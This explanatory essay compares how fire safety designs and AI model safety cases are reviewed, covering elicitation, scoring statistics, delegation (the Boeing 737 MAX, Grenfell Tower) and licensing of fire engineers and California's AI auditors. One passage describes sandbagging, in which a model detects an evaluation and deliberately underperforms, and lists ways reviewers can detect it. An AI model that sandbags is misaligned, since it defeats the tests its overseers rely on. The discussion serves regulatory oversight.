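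Judging the questions is harder. Some may have a wrong answer in the key or refer to a missing diagram, so that even an expert would get them wrong. These faults matter because they make the model look less able than it is. The Code obliges the developer to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If 20 of the 200 questions are faulty, there is a 59 percent chance that the five samples include none of them. The official would need 27 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The AI Office is entitled to ask for more samples, but it then needs a virologist to recognize the faulty ones. The official also has to trust that the developer picked the samples at random, unless the developer hands over its records. In California, the published report need only summarize the assessments, so officials might not see any of the questions.

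After choosing the tests, the developer has to make a serious effort to get the model to pass them, which specialists call elicitation. This can mean writing better prompts, giving the model tools and more computing time, or training it further on the task. The Code requires this effort to match at least what a relevant attacker could manage, and also how customers are likely to use the model.

The official can read in the report how many attempts the model had, which tools it used and whether the testers worked with a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The version matters because a model trained to refuse questions about viruses may score close to zero on a test about viruses even if it could otherwise answer correctly. If the report gives no refusal rate, the official should ask for one.

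An official can't tell from the report how good the testers were at getting correct answers out of the model. Suppose the model answers 36 of the 200 questions correctly, and the developer treats any score below 50 as acceptable. Another team then works on the same model for a month and gets 70 correct answers. The model is acceptable by the first team's result and dangerous by the second's, but the first team's report would contain no sign of the problem. In the market hall example, the choice between a medium and a fast fire likewise decided whether the design was acceptable. A reviewer who knew about foam could have spotted that mistake by reading, but to find out whether the testers missed something, somebody has to get access to the model and test it again.

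The official can do more to check the pass mark. The developer should have set it in its framework before running the tests, and anyone can compare the dates of the two. California's companies must publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, while European signatories must keep a log of changes. A developer that quietly raised the mark after seeing a bad score might therefore leave a record of the change.

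It is harder for the official to check why the mark is 50 and not 30. The Code requires the developer to choose something measurable and to leave an "appropriate" safety margin, but "appropriate" is about as vague for the official as "adequate" is for a building authority. Schwab argues that outsiders should assess whether the framework itself is adequate, and considers this perhaps the most important check and also the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists. Internal records also matter, because a developer might run the test six times with different settings and report only the lowest score. That would break the Code, which calls for all relevant results, but the report would look the same as an honest one.

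Even a score of zero proves less than it seems to, and an official can work out how much less with ordinary statistics. Suppose the model also fails all 50 of a set of longer tasks. If the tasks are similar and independent, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate r that satisfies

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives an r of about 6 percent. Someone who could make 50 attempts at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They would still have to recognize which attempt had worked, and a graduate might not. But a reviewer who sees "0 out of 50" should ask how many attempts a determined person would get.

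Finally, the developer has to infer from the tests how the model will behave in real use. The official can check whether the report covers the version that went on sale, and whether it lists the events that would make its argument no longer valid. A signatory that later gives its model new tools must update the report if the change is material. To find out whether such a change has been made, the official needs the company's internal records, or at least an outsider who is watching the product closely.

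The developer has to argue that volunteers who plan a harmless procedure face much the same difficulties as an attacker would, because testing this directly would mean helping someone make a weapon. A specialist can judge whether the argument is plausible, but two good specialists might disagree. A careful official with only the document will therefore catch a safety case that is incomplete or inconsistent, but will probably accept a complete and consistent one that rests on weak tests.

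All this concerns the simplest type of safety case, which developers may not be able to rely on for much longer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The developer of such a model can't argue that the model is unable to hack anything, so it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse. The official then has to judge how well filters and refusals work against people trying to get round them. That judgement depends even more on hands-on testing, because people might use methods that nobody has documented.

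### How fire designs and AI safety cases compare

A fire engineer and an AI developer both argue about a disaster that has not happened. They cannot stage it, so they pick a few scenarios and reason from a simplified version of the real thing. Either may leave out a scenario, use a figure out of habit or put the safety margin on the wrong quantity. Both arguments may also depend on what other people do years later, such as a manager booking a furniture fair in the building or a customer connecting a chatbot to new software.

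Some of the differences make the AI reviewer's work easier. An evaluator can run the actual model, not a simulation of it, thousands of times before release and start afresh after each attempt, whereas no council could set fire to Stansted to test Arup's predictions about smoke. A reviewer who doubts a developer's figure can often settle the matter fastest by repeating the test, so an AI regulator that reads only documents gives up its main advantage over building authorities.

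There are also very few developers. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, and notes that only a small number of providers fall under the safety chapter. A single office can read every Model Report and soon learn what a normal one looks like, whereas a Scottish council officer rarely sees a complex design. The office can also compare reports. If four developers found that a month of extra effort doubled their models' scores and a fifth found no gain, the office has good reason to ask the fifth why.

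The field is small, so a regulator who wants an expert with no ties to any developer will have few to choose from. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the documents under SB 53. These moves were not improper, and the last presumably gave the state a knowledgeable official.

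A mistake in the market hall's design endangers the 1,500 people inside it, but a flaw in a popular AI model can affect far more people because it is present everywhere the model is used. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Missing a flaw is therefore much more harmful, even though the flaw is no harder to find, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence.

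It also makes a thorough review affordable. Spending $10 million to check one market hall would be unreasonable, but that is only 2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 covers in full, and one review protects every user. From January 2027, New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new office, so the money need not come from general taxation.

Mistakes may also come to light sooner than they do in buildings. People begin probing a new AI model on the day it comes out, and they will probably discover an overlooked ability within weeks if it is something many of them try. The Code also commits signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. An AI regulator will therefore get plenty of feedback about small failures,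 but hardly any about the kind the laws exist to prevent. Large-scale attacks remain rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that last year's reviews were right.

Knowledge of AI models goes out of date faster than knowledge of fire, which makes the reviewer's job harder. A fire engineer who learned in 1990 how polyurethane foam burns can still use that knowledge. A tester of AI models who spent 2025 away from the subject would have missed several generations of models and better ways of getting them to perform. A building also changes little after approval, apart from what people bring into it. Under the Code, developers should update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. A regulator with ten such developers could expect about 20 reports a year, as many as there are complex fire designs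 in Scotland, and each report might rely on methods that were not in the last.

AI safety cases also have less science behind them than fire designs do. Fire engineers argue about which growth rate to use, but they have four standard rates to choose from and measurements of how fast real furniture burns. No equation connects 36 correct answers out of 200 with the chance that someone makes a virus. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". The Code therefore calls repeatedly for "state of the art" methods, though any list of them would soon be out of date.

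This also makes it difficult to copy New Zealand, where the government wrote down the inputs so that ordinary officers could check them. If an AI regulator published a standard set of tests and pass marks now, it would have little evidence for the marks, developers would prepare for the tests, and the tests might be too easy for new models within a year. Fixed tests would still be useful as a minimum, provided that nobody mistook them for the whole review.

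The last difference has no real counterpart in fire safety. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a sofa burns the same way in a laboratory as in a living room. The Code's definition of deception includes sandbagging, in which a model detects an evaluation and deliberately does worse, and signatories must use methods that reduce this risk. Sandbagging is especially serious for an inability argument, which rests entirely on the model's failures, because a model that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do the task.

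Repeating the test doesn't solve this, since the model may recognize the second test as well. A reviewer has to look for other signs of sandbagging, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning, examining its internal activity, or training it on the task to see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. The Code allows for testers to have such access where appropriate. Officials who have only the Model Report can see that the developer says it looked for sandbagging, and how it says it did so. To judge whether the developer looked hard enough, they need someone who has done the same work, and most people with that experience are likely to work for the developers or the few organizations that test models for them.

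## Leaving the check to the developer's side

If most of the people who can judge AI safety cases work for the companies that write them, a regulator could let those people do the judging. Under this arrangement, called delegation, people whom the regulated company employs or chooses carry out the regulator's checks. Governments have delegated checks on buildings and aircraft for decades, partly to save money and partly because people outside an industry may not know enough to do them well.

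### Who employs, picks and pays the checker

In self-certification, the designer's own firm declares that the design meets the regulations. Sweden comes close to this. According to Meacham's study for the Scottish Government, Swedish law makes whoever pays for a building responsible for compliance. Before work starts, that person must get clearance from the local building committee by submitting technical documents and a plan for inspections and tests. The fire design itself often gets little detailed review. If the builder has nobody competent, the committee can insist on a specially certified expert for particular checks, such as whether the escape routes are wide enough.

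Norway approves firms to do design work at one of three levels of difficulty, and a contractor must first show that it has a quality management system. This approach has caused problems especially with fire designs, because nobody is clearly responsible for settling disagreements between the fire service and the designer.

In England, the Building Act 1984 introduced competition by letting builders hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the council. For years the only one was the National House Building Council, but others could register from 1997. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), set up by the government after the Grenfell Tower fire, counts around 80 such firms today. This is an improvement on self-certification because the inspector doesn't work for the designer, but the builder still chooses and pays the inspector, and decides whether to hire the same firm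 again.

A private inspector in England also has no power to force a builder to fix anything. If the builder ignores an objection, the inspector has to hand the job back to the council, which can issue orders and prosecute. The panel heard that some inspectors may put off the handover to avoid upsetting a client.

Australian states have allowed private certifiers since the late 1990s. In New South Wales, a 2013 review by George Maltabarow found that the companies that installed fire safety systems were certifying their own work, so in effect the owner or developer decided who was competent. About half of all complex building approvals there involved some engineered solutions.

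The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes engineers at Boeing and other manufacturers to decide on its behalf whether parts of a new aircraft meet its rules. These designees are paid by the company whose work they check.

| | Self-certification | Private inspectors | Aviation designees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Designer's or builder's firm | Separate inspection firm | Manufacturer |
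| Who picks | Builder | Builder | Manufacturer, subject to FAA approval |
| Who pays | Builder | Builder | Manufacturer |
| What the public body still does | Gives clearance to start (Sweden) or approves firms (Norway) | Enforces the rules when an inspector hands a job back (England) | Certifies the aircraft and can keep any decision for itself |

### Why delegation seemed to work in aviation

An engineer who has spent five years on a flight control system knows things about it that aren't in any file, such as which test needed three attempts. Similarly, the fire engineer for the market hall might know that its owner hoped to book furniture fairs, even though the report assumed the hall would show sculpture. Delegation gives the decision to someone who already knows these things.

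Spinardi made this argument about aviation in 2016. The FAA had long recognized that government staff could not keep up with every technology in an airliner, so it recruited senior industry engineers to help judge reliability. Drug regulators also depend on companies for data and analysis, but Spinardi thinks they have never acknowledged the problem. He quotes the sociologist John Downer, who describes the FAA as quietly assessing the people who build aeroplanes because it can't fully assess the aeroplanes.

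Spinardi gave two reasons why this kept passengers safe. First, airliners change slowly. Metal fatigue destroyed several Comets, the first jet airliners, in the 1950s, and manufacturers have been wary of radical designs ever since. They wait to use a new technology until it has proved reliable elsewhere, for instance in military aircraft, so the record of the last model is a good guide to the next. Second, a crash kills many people at once and puts the manufacturer's name in the news, so the company has a commercial interest in safety.

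He doubted that fire engineering met the second condition. Some large firms guard their reputations, but many small firms also do this work, and they may close long before a fire tests their buildings. Meacham also opposed self-certification for fire engineers, because a complex design requires knowledge of combustion, structures, human behaviour and computer models, and few if any engineers have full knowledge of them all. Meacham thought a firm with specialists in all these fields might eventually qualify if outsiders audited it and its staff could report problems confidentially.

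### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Spinardi's two conditions seemed to hold. The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that first flew in 1967, and Boeing had as much reputation to lose as any manufacturer. But in its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had made slow change a selling point. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

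Boeing therefore had a reason to present new functions as part of existing systems. Minutes of a 2013 company meeting record the concern that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. Staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design.

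A review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The team thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

The case for designees is that they know things the regulator doesn't. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the House committee, several of Boeing's authorized engineers knew about the test pilot's result, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

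In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of the authorized engineers who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These engineers had the right knowledge for the checks delegated to them, but they worked for managers with a delivery schedule.

The system was also no longer the one Spinardi described. The FAA used to appoint and supervise Boeing's designees individually. From 2009, Boeing chose them itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. This removed the direct link between the engineer and the regulator, though it probably looked like a minor administrative saving at the time, because the same sort of engineer was doing the same sort of work.

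The damage to Boeing's reputation was severe. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, Boeing lost around $20 billion by most estimates, and its chief executive lost his job. These consequences came too late to influence the people who decided in 2013 how to describe MCAS. Their immediate worry was Airbus, whose rival A320neo was winning orders. A company can sincerely fear a crash and still make a dangerous decision if nobody involved expects that decision to cause one.

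One disastrous design in decades of very safe flying is still a good record by most standards, and Congress kept delegation. A December 2020 law restored the FAA's power to approve each designee and forbade companies to interfere with designees' work. It also barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency had examined the company's assumptions about how people would react. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX, which it could do because it still had its own inspectors. It began sharing that job with Boeing again only in September 2025.

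### What went wrong at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire in a flat in Grenfell Tower, a block of public housing in west London, spread to the new cladding outside and climbed the building. Seventy-two people died. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examines how everyone involved in the 2012–2016 refurbishment failed to prevent the use of aluminium panels with a highly combustible plastic core. Official guidance dealt directly with external walls and combustible cladding, so finding the fault didn't require an elaborate smoke model and was easier than most checks in a performance-based design.

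The organization that managed Grenfell Tower hired a consultancy, Exova, to write a fire safety strategy. According to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects*, the strategy stated that the work would have "no adverse impact" on the spread of fire outside the building, and that a future version would confirm this. Exova never produced that version. Its engineer, Terence Ashton, believed throughout that the panels would be zinc, although emails he received referred to aluminium. He answered the design team's narrow questions about parts of the wall but did not consider the wall as a whole.

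Others made his job harder. The architects were slow to send information, and the main contractor, Rydon, never appointed the fire engineer it had repeatedly promised. The Inquiry took this into account and still concluded that Exova's work fell "a long way short" of what a reasonably competent fire engineer would have done.

Exova did have an internal check, but according to Inside Housing's *Fire engineer signed off Grenfell assessment as “fine”*, a senior engineer reviewed its report on the tower's existing condition and passed it as "fine" despite omissions and assumptions. On another occasion, a colleague identified a "rather fundamental" departure from official guidance. Ashton replied that he hoped building control would not spot it, which the Inquiry called irresponsible. His hope makes sense only if the designer knows more than the checker. That gap in expertise is supposed to be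 the reason for trusting the designer, but here it had become a way to get a bad design through.

Kensington and Chelsea council owned Grenfell Tower and ran building control for the project, so this was not a direct test of private inspectors. John Hoban, the surveyor responsible, had worked in the council's building control department for over 25 years. He received the application in August 2014, and the drawings that followed nearly two months later were incomplete and partly out of date. The Inquiry found that he should have rejected the application. Hoban explained that he had been trying to "work with" the applicant.

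The council had a qualified fire engineer, who advised that there was too little information about smoke ventilation to approve the plans, but Hoban approved them anyway. He did not know how the plastic core would behave in a fire. He accepted the manufacturer's statement that its insulation suited tall buildings, and told the Inquiry that he would have needed a fire engineer to interpret test evidence. He never asked for the missing part of Exova's strategy, and he overlooked combustible material in the window panels partly because he was relying on Exova's involvement. He visited less often while the cladding was going up, because his workload had grown and he trusted the professionals. He made no visits between mid-May and mid-August 2015.

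Rydon, the contractor, assumed that others, including the council's building control, would identify any problems. The council was relying on the fire engineer, Exova, which was hoping that the council would miss something. Each took another's involvement as evidence that someone had checked the wall. The Inquiry concluded that Exova's involvement had given the design team and the client "a false sense of security". An extra expert can make a building less safe if everyone else checks less carefully and the expert doesn't do the work.

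Competition may explain why a public official behaved so much like a supplier. The Inquiry found that many people in the industry saw building control as a source of advice and assistance. It thought this was partly because commercial interests had entered the system. According to the Building Control Independent Panel's summary of the finding, private inspectors had an incentive to win and keep clients, and councils that competed with them acquired a similar conflict of interest. Delegating some checks to private firms can therefore weaken the checks that public bodies still carry out.

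It is hard to say how much this mattered at Grenfell. Staff cuts had left Hoban with about 130 projects at once, and he lacked some of the knowledge he needed. He resigned ten weeks before the fire because, he said, he could not do the job the way he had learned to. An official with a tenth of the work and no competitors might have asked about the panels, or might have trusted Exova as much as Hoban did.

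### Whether builders should choose their inspector

In 2017, after the fire, the Royal Academy of Engineering told a government review that private inspectors had "significant conflicts of interest", because they hoped for repeat business from the owners and contractors whose work they checked. The Academy, which Meacham quotes at length, also made the less noticed complaint that councils lost technical expertise as work moved to private inspectors, even though councils still had to act when an inspector referred a problem to them. Councils also became less able to notice changes in building practice and report them to those who wrote the regulations.

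Michael Lambert had considered the same conflict two years earlier in a review for New South Wales, and had decided to keep private certifiers. He acknowledged that certifiers were accountable to the public but depended on good relations with builders for commercial success. After looking at alternatives, he concluded that most certifiers were "seeking to do the right thing in the right way". He preferred to make them more accountable, through a written practice guide for their duties and an agreed protocol with councils, and to build a culture of professionalism.

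Lambert may well have been right about most certifiers, but the builder does not have to hire a typical one. If 90% of England's 80 or so private firms were strict, a builder who wanted a lenient one would still have about eight to choose from. Better training and clearer duties would reduce that number, but the remaining lenient firms would attract the projects that most needed a strict one.

Some evidence from Australia suggests that professional culture was slow to improve. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Involvement of fire authorities in building design* (2021) lists conduct that people in the industry had reported among fire engineers. Some designed buildings to avoid the legal triggers for consulting the fire brigade. Others recommended a solution equivalent to the standard one even though they believed the standard one was not safe enough. Some assumed things in their reports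 that they could easily have found out, such as what the cladding was made of. The paper does not estimate how common this was. The board's proposed remedy included another code of conduct.

New South Wales has since added a regulator, the state's building commission. *Why fire safety must take account of culture and compliance* (MacDonald, 2025) reports that the commission can withhold permission to occupy a building and publicly names builders who break the rules. A certifier who gives in to a client is less dangerous under this arrangement, because the commission can still keep people out of the building.

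England has begun to stop builders from choosing who checks their work. Since the Building Safety Act 2022, a public regulator has acted as the building control authority for higher-risk buildings, mainly tall residential blocks. The panel wants to end the choice for other buildings too. Private firms would still carry out inspections, but a public body would assign each job according to competence, capacity and risk. The panel also suggests exploring set fees, so that firms could not win work by charging less for less thorough inspections. The panel's approach seems better than Lambert's, because it keeps the private inspectors' knowledge while removing their reason to please the builder. However, it would not fix a shortage of competent inspectors, and the panel expects the change to take several years.

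### What an AI regulator would be relying on

Frontier developers already write, test and approve their own safety cases. This is much like Swedish self-certification, except that AI developers don't need clearance to start. Even calling it delegation is a stretch. The FAA had a decision to make and handed part of it to Boeing's engineers, who then owed the FAA a duty. An AI company's testers generally owe the regulator no such duty, and an official who becomes unhappy with their work has no delegated authority to take back.

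In the virus test from the last section, a second team's higher score turned an acceptable result into a dangerous one. If both teams worked for the developer, the official would find out only if the testers told their manager, the manager didn't explain the result away, and somebody put it in the report. The second team might also finish a week before the planned release, when a competitor may be about to release its own model. Boeing's ten-second simulator result was the same kind of finding, and it stayed inside the company even though some of the people who knew about it were supposed to be acting for the FAA.

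Slow change, the first of aviation's supposed safeguards, is mostly missing in AI. A new model may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could, so a good record with the last one is weak evidence about the next. Some releases are minor and don't need to be treated like a new aircraft, but the MAX shows the risk of letting the manufacturer decide which changes are minor. The European Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside testing, which gives developers a reason to play down new abilities, much as Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS. The AI Office would do well to look hardest at the reports that claim the least has changed.

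Reputation is a more promising safeguard. The leading AI developers are few, large and well known, more like Boeing than a three-person fire consultancy, and a disaster that people traced to one of their models would do that company serious harm. But a disaster involving AI can be harder to trace than a plane crash, which leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a manufacturer's name. Someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack may leave no sign of which model helped, or whether it made any difference. Fear for its reputation will therefore push a developer to fix failures that customers notice and post online more than to look for a rare one that nobody could trace to it.

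Even if a regulator shouldn't let a developer's staff judge the safety case, it can still get useful evidence from them. It could require each developer to name the engineers responsible for the main tests, then interview them without their managers present and ask what worried them. California's SB 53 goes a little way towards this by protecting certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger and by requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel for concerns.

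That would help when a tester has found something alarming and can't get anyone to listen, but not when the tester never saw a problem because everyone at the developer runs the tests the same way. Exova's senior reviewer passed the firm's report without any obvious pressure to do so, and would probably have told an interviewer at the time that the report was fine.

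## Licensing the engineer instead of checking the design

Exova needed no licence to write a fire safety strategy for Grenfell Tower. Anyone in Britain may set up as a fire engineer, whereas a doctor has to satisfy a regulator before treating patients. Licensure is a legal rule that only people who have shown they hold the required qualifications may do or sign a particular kind of work. Licensure is attractive to a regulator who knows too little to judge designs, because judging a person once may be easier than judging everything that person produces. A council officer who can't tell whether a fire in the market hall would grow at a medium or a fast rate can still check that the engineer who chose the rate has a licence.

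### What goes into a licence

The law can reserve the title, so that only licensed people may call themselves fire engineers, or it can reserve the work, so that only licensed people may do it. If it reserves only the title, an unlicensed person can still do the work under another name, such as "fire consultant".

To get a licence, a candidate normally takes an accredited degree and then works for some years under a licensed engineer. The supervisor sees things that no examination can test, such as what the candidate does when a client wants a different answer. To show that they know enough, the candidate then sits an examination or a panel of senior engineers reviews their past work. Successful candidates accept a code of conduct and are allowed to sign designs. If they sign bad ones, a disciplinary body can take the licence away.

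Spinardi considers a profession's code of conduct as essential as its knowledge. Licensing relies on how individual engineers behave, whereas delegation in aviation relies on the manufacturer's reputation, so licensing better suits an industry with many small firms.

A licence also gives an engineer a reason to refuse when a manager pushes them to change an assumption. The engineer can say that signing would put their career at risk, and the manager can't give the job to an unlicensed colleague. The manager can still look for another licensed engineer who will sign, so refusing works best when nearly all of them would refuse.

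A licence doesn't show whether the engineer suits the job. Fire Safety Matters' *Single Construction Regulator and Fire Engineering* distinguishes competence to hold a title from competence to do a particular task on a particular project. An excellent designer of hospitals may never have dealt with a hall full of foam furniture. Somebody still has to match the engineer to the building, and that takes some knowledge of both.

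### Structural engineering as the working model

Structural engineers already work this way. In England and Wales, building control may note whether the engineer has used the government's guidance on structures, but according to Spinardi it does not normally question the calculations.

Scotland goes further by letting an approved professional certify, under the Building (Scotland) Act 2003, that a design meets the building regulations. The council accepts the certificate without further checks. The professional must be experienced and work for a reputable company with proper checking procedures, so a colleague should have checked the figures before the certificate is issued. Councils unsure whether a design complies can usually ask Scottish ministers for a formal view, but Meacham's report for the Scottish Government notes that ministers will not give one on anything an approved professional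 has certified.

This is a lot of trust, and it rests partly on how much structural engineers agree. Two of them designing an ordinary office floor in Britain will both allow for about 250 kilograms of people and furniture per square metre, because the code gives that figure, and multiply it by 1.5 for safety. They may choose different beams, but either floor should stand. But two fire engineers working on the market hall could choose fire growth rates that differ by a factor of four, and each could defend the choice.

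Structural defects, unlike fire safety defects, also tend to show up in daily use, and the owner can find out who signed the drawings. A disciplinary body therefore has cases to hear, and other engineers learn from them. Spinardi does not compare failure rates for structures checked by councils and those certified by engineers, so the evidence that certification is equally safe is indirect. But if certified structures were often defective, someone would probably have noticed by now.

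### Why fire engineers did not get the same trust

The United States licenses the engineers who sign fire designs, but authorities there still examine the designs in detail. Most large cities have engineers on staff who review designs, and their building departments often require an outside review as well. Small towns have fewer options, and Meacham's report for the Scottish Government describes some that reject unusual designs, some that hire a reviewer and some that rely on the designer's qualifications. American authorities therefore rely more on the licence when they are less able to check the engineer's work.

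Since 1996, the Institution of Fire Engineers in the UK has been able to register members in the national grades, such as chartered engineer. Spinardi considers registration a weak guarantee because fire engineers can practise without it.

New Zealand had even less control when Meacham reported on it in 2018. Anyone could use the title "engineer" or practice engineering. Fire engineers could register voluntarily, and this generally worked well for those who did. But people in the trade told Meacham that unqualified practitioners were taking up a lot of the building authorities' time, and that some of them worked for the authorities. A voluntary register has little effect on the people it would exclude, because they don't apply. Some authorities also kept lists of fire engineers, but these relied largely on what the engineers reported about themselves and didn't seem to work either.

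Making registration compulsory would close the gap, but in 2016 Spinardi doubted that the profession was ready for it. Many younger fire engineers had doctorates and little experience. Older ones often had less education but decades of work on buildings that followed the prescriptive rules. The older engineers might fail an examination in fluid dynamics, and a requirement for 15 years' practice would exclude the younger ones. Accreditation depends on established members of a profession judging newcomers, and it was not clear that fire engineers agreed enough about what a good engineer should know. Spinardi quotes Ben Bradford, who chaired a professional standards group in the industry, calling the profession "in its infancy" and its members "very fragmented".

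Meacham reached much the same conclusion two years later. Fire engineers had plenty of guides and codes of practice, but none as robust as those structural engineers used. The profession had no internationally agreed list of core competencies and no single qualification that was widely accepted as proof of competence.

Professional bodies have since done the easy part of this work, which is writing down what fire engineers should know. The Society of Fire Protection Engineers' (SFPE) *Core Competencies* describes the minimum knowledge, skills and experience for practice. In Australia, the Warren Centre's *Fire Safety Engineering Competencies Report* proposes a two-stage framework that starts with what any engineer should be able to do and adds knowledge specific to fire. But in December 2025, the Fire Engineers Advisory Panel's *Authoritative Statement* still found no single recognized way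 into the profession in the UK, and wide variation in the skills of practising engineers.

The objection that the profession is young will fade as it matures, but the other objection will remain because fires are rare. Spinardi and colleagues ask whether self-regulation suits an infrequent and uncertain risk at all. A rough calculation shows that the rarity of fires weakens discipline more than any other part of licensure.

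Suppose an incompetent engineer signs two complex designs a year for 30 years and half of them are unsafe. By retirement, the engineer has 30 unsafe buildings with an average age of 15 years, which makes 450 building-years. If one building in a thousand has a serious fire each year, the expected number of serious fires in those buildings is 0.45, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.45) ≈ 36 percent

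So the engineer has nearly a two-in-three chance of finishing a long career of bad work without a serious fire in any of their unsafe buildings. A disciplinary body that waits for complaints will never hear of most such engineers. To find them, it would have to pick finished designs at random and have someone competent check them, so licensing would still require checking designs.

### Registering fire engineers after Grenfell

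In 2024 the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended regulating fire engineers without waiting until the profession was ready. It wanted the law to recognize and protect the profession, and an independent body to set standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct. It also recommended that every application to build or refurbish a higher-risk building include a safety strategy from a registered fire engineer, with a second submission to the building authority when the work was complete. Unlike the Scottish arrangement for structures, this would therefore combine licensing the engineer with checking the design.

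The government accepted these recommendations and in April 2025 convened a panel to set out what a competent fire engineer should know. The housing ministry (MHCLG) lists Luke Bisby and José Torero among the members on its page *Fire Engineers Advisory Panel*. Nine years earlier, they and Spinardi had raised doubts about self-regulation.

The panel wants the law to protect both the title and the work. The reserved work would be the fire safety strategy, a term that has had no authoritative definition. Under the panel's definition, the engineer has to demonstrate how the building will perform throughout a fire and state the assumptions and any uncertainties. The engineer also has to explain how the safety systems depend on each other and how managers should look after them. This is very close to a safety case. An engineer who wrote such a strategy for the market hall would have to put the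 growth rate and the reason for choosing it where the council could find them.

New fire engineers would take an accredited degree, or an apprenticeship of the same standard, and then practise for a set period under a registered engineer. To stay on the register, they would have to keep training and obey an enforceable code.

The panel also advises holding fire engineers who work for building control and the fire services to comparable standards. Of its recommendations, this one does the most to narrow the gap in expertise between the engineers who write designs and the officers who review them. If only the designers had to qualify, the officers would know no more than before and might feel less entitled to question the designs.

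The UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) promises a law under which only registered people could call themselves fire engineers or do the work reserved for the profession. All practising fire engineers would have to demonstrate their competence, whatever their experience or qualifications. This is stricter than automatically registering everyone already in the trade, which would give official approval to the people whose uneven standards prompted the reform. But the requirement could shrink a workforce that is already too small, so the government may phase the change in.

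Progress by late 2026 was modest. The regulator needs primary legislation, and the government had promised to consult on the details during 2026. Building Engineer's *What to expect from Fire Engineering Reform*, written that year, still lists as undecided whether an existing body or a new one will regulate fire engineers. The government had also not decided whether the scheme would cover the whole UK. Scotland's own call for evidence on regulating the profession closed in April 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Building Regulations*. In March, a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) announced £70 million for the workforce, to be shared between fire engineering and building control. According to the IFE's *A single construction regulator*, work on a wider regulator for the whole industry is expected to begin from 2028.

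More than two years after the Inquiry's final report, Britain had a description of a competent fire engineer but no compulsory register. If the first students on the new route start a one-year master's course in autumn 2027 and then need, say, four years of supervised practice, they will register in 2032, 15 years after the fire.

It is also uncertain how much a licence would have helped at Grenfell Tower, where finding the fault didn't take rare knowledge. Passing an examination would not have made Exova's engineer look at the whole wall, but a legal duty to cover the whole building and the risk of losing his livelihood might have.

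### California's register of AI auditors

AI has no licensed profession of any kind, but California has taken a first step. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. (SB 813, signed alongside it, deals with how outside organizations assess AI systems.)

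A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, as SB 53 requires it to, would seem to count. The definition less clearly covers a team that spends a month trying to get a model to help make a virus, because the team is testing the model and not the company's controls. California has begun with the people who check on companies, and doesn't require the people inside the developer who write the safety case to register. Britain plans to begin with their counterparts in fire engineering, the people who write fire strategies.

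The independence rules bar auditors from auditing their own work and from having any financial or other relationship with the company that would impair their judgment, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. Auditors must also keep their documentation for ten years and tell the company about any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. They may not stop their employees from reporting misconduct to the state.

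An earlier version had stricter employment rules. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it barred auditors from accepting employment with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start discussing one the day after it ends. It also narrows the second bar to individuals who, during the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it.

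Dropping the first bar matters in such a small field. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, even if they have told no one. But a 12-month ban on joining the most attractive employers would deter some good people from auditing, and the state needs more auditors. A ban limited to the person who leads an audit might have been a reasonable compromise.

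AB 1405 registers auditors without testing their competence. An applicant supplies a name, contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. It does not need any particular certificate, degree or experience. The auditor must ensure that its team has the knowledge and skills for each job, but the auditor itself judges whether the team does. The registry must prominently state that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

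| | UK fire engineers, as planned | California AI auditors, from 2029 |
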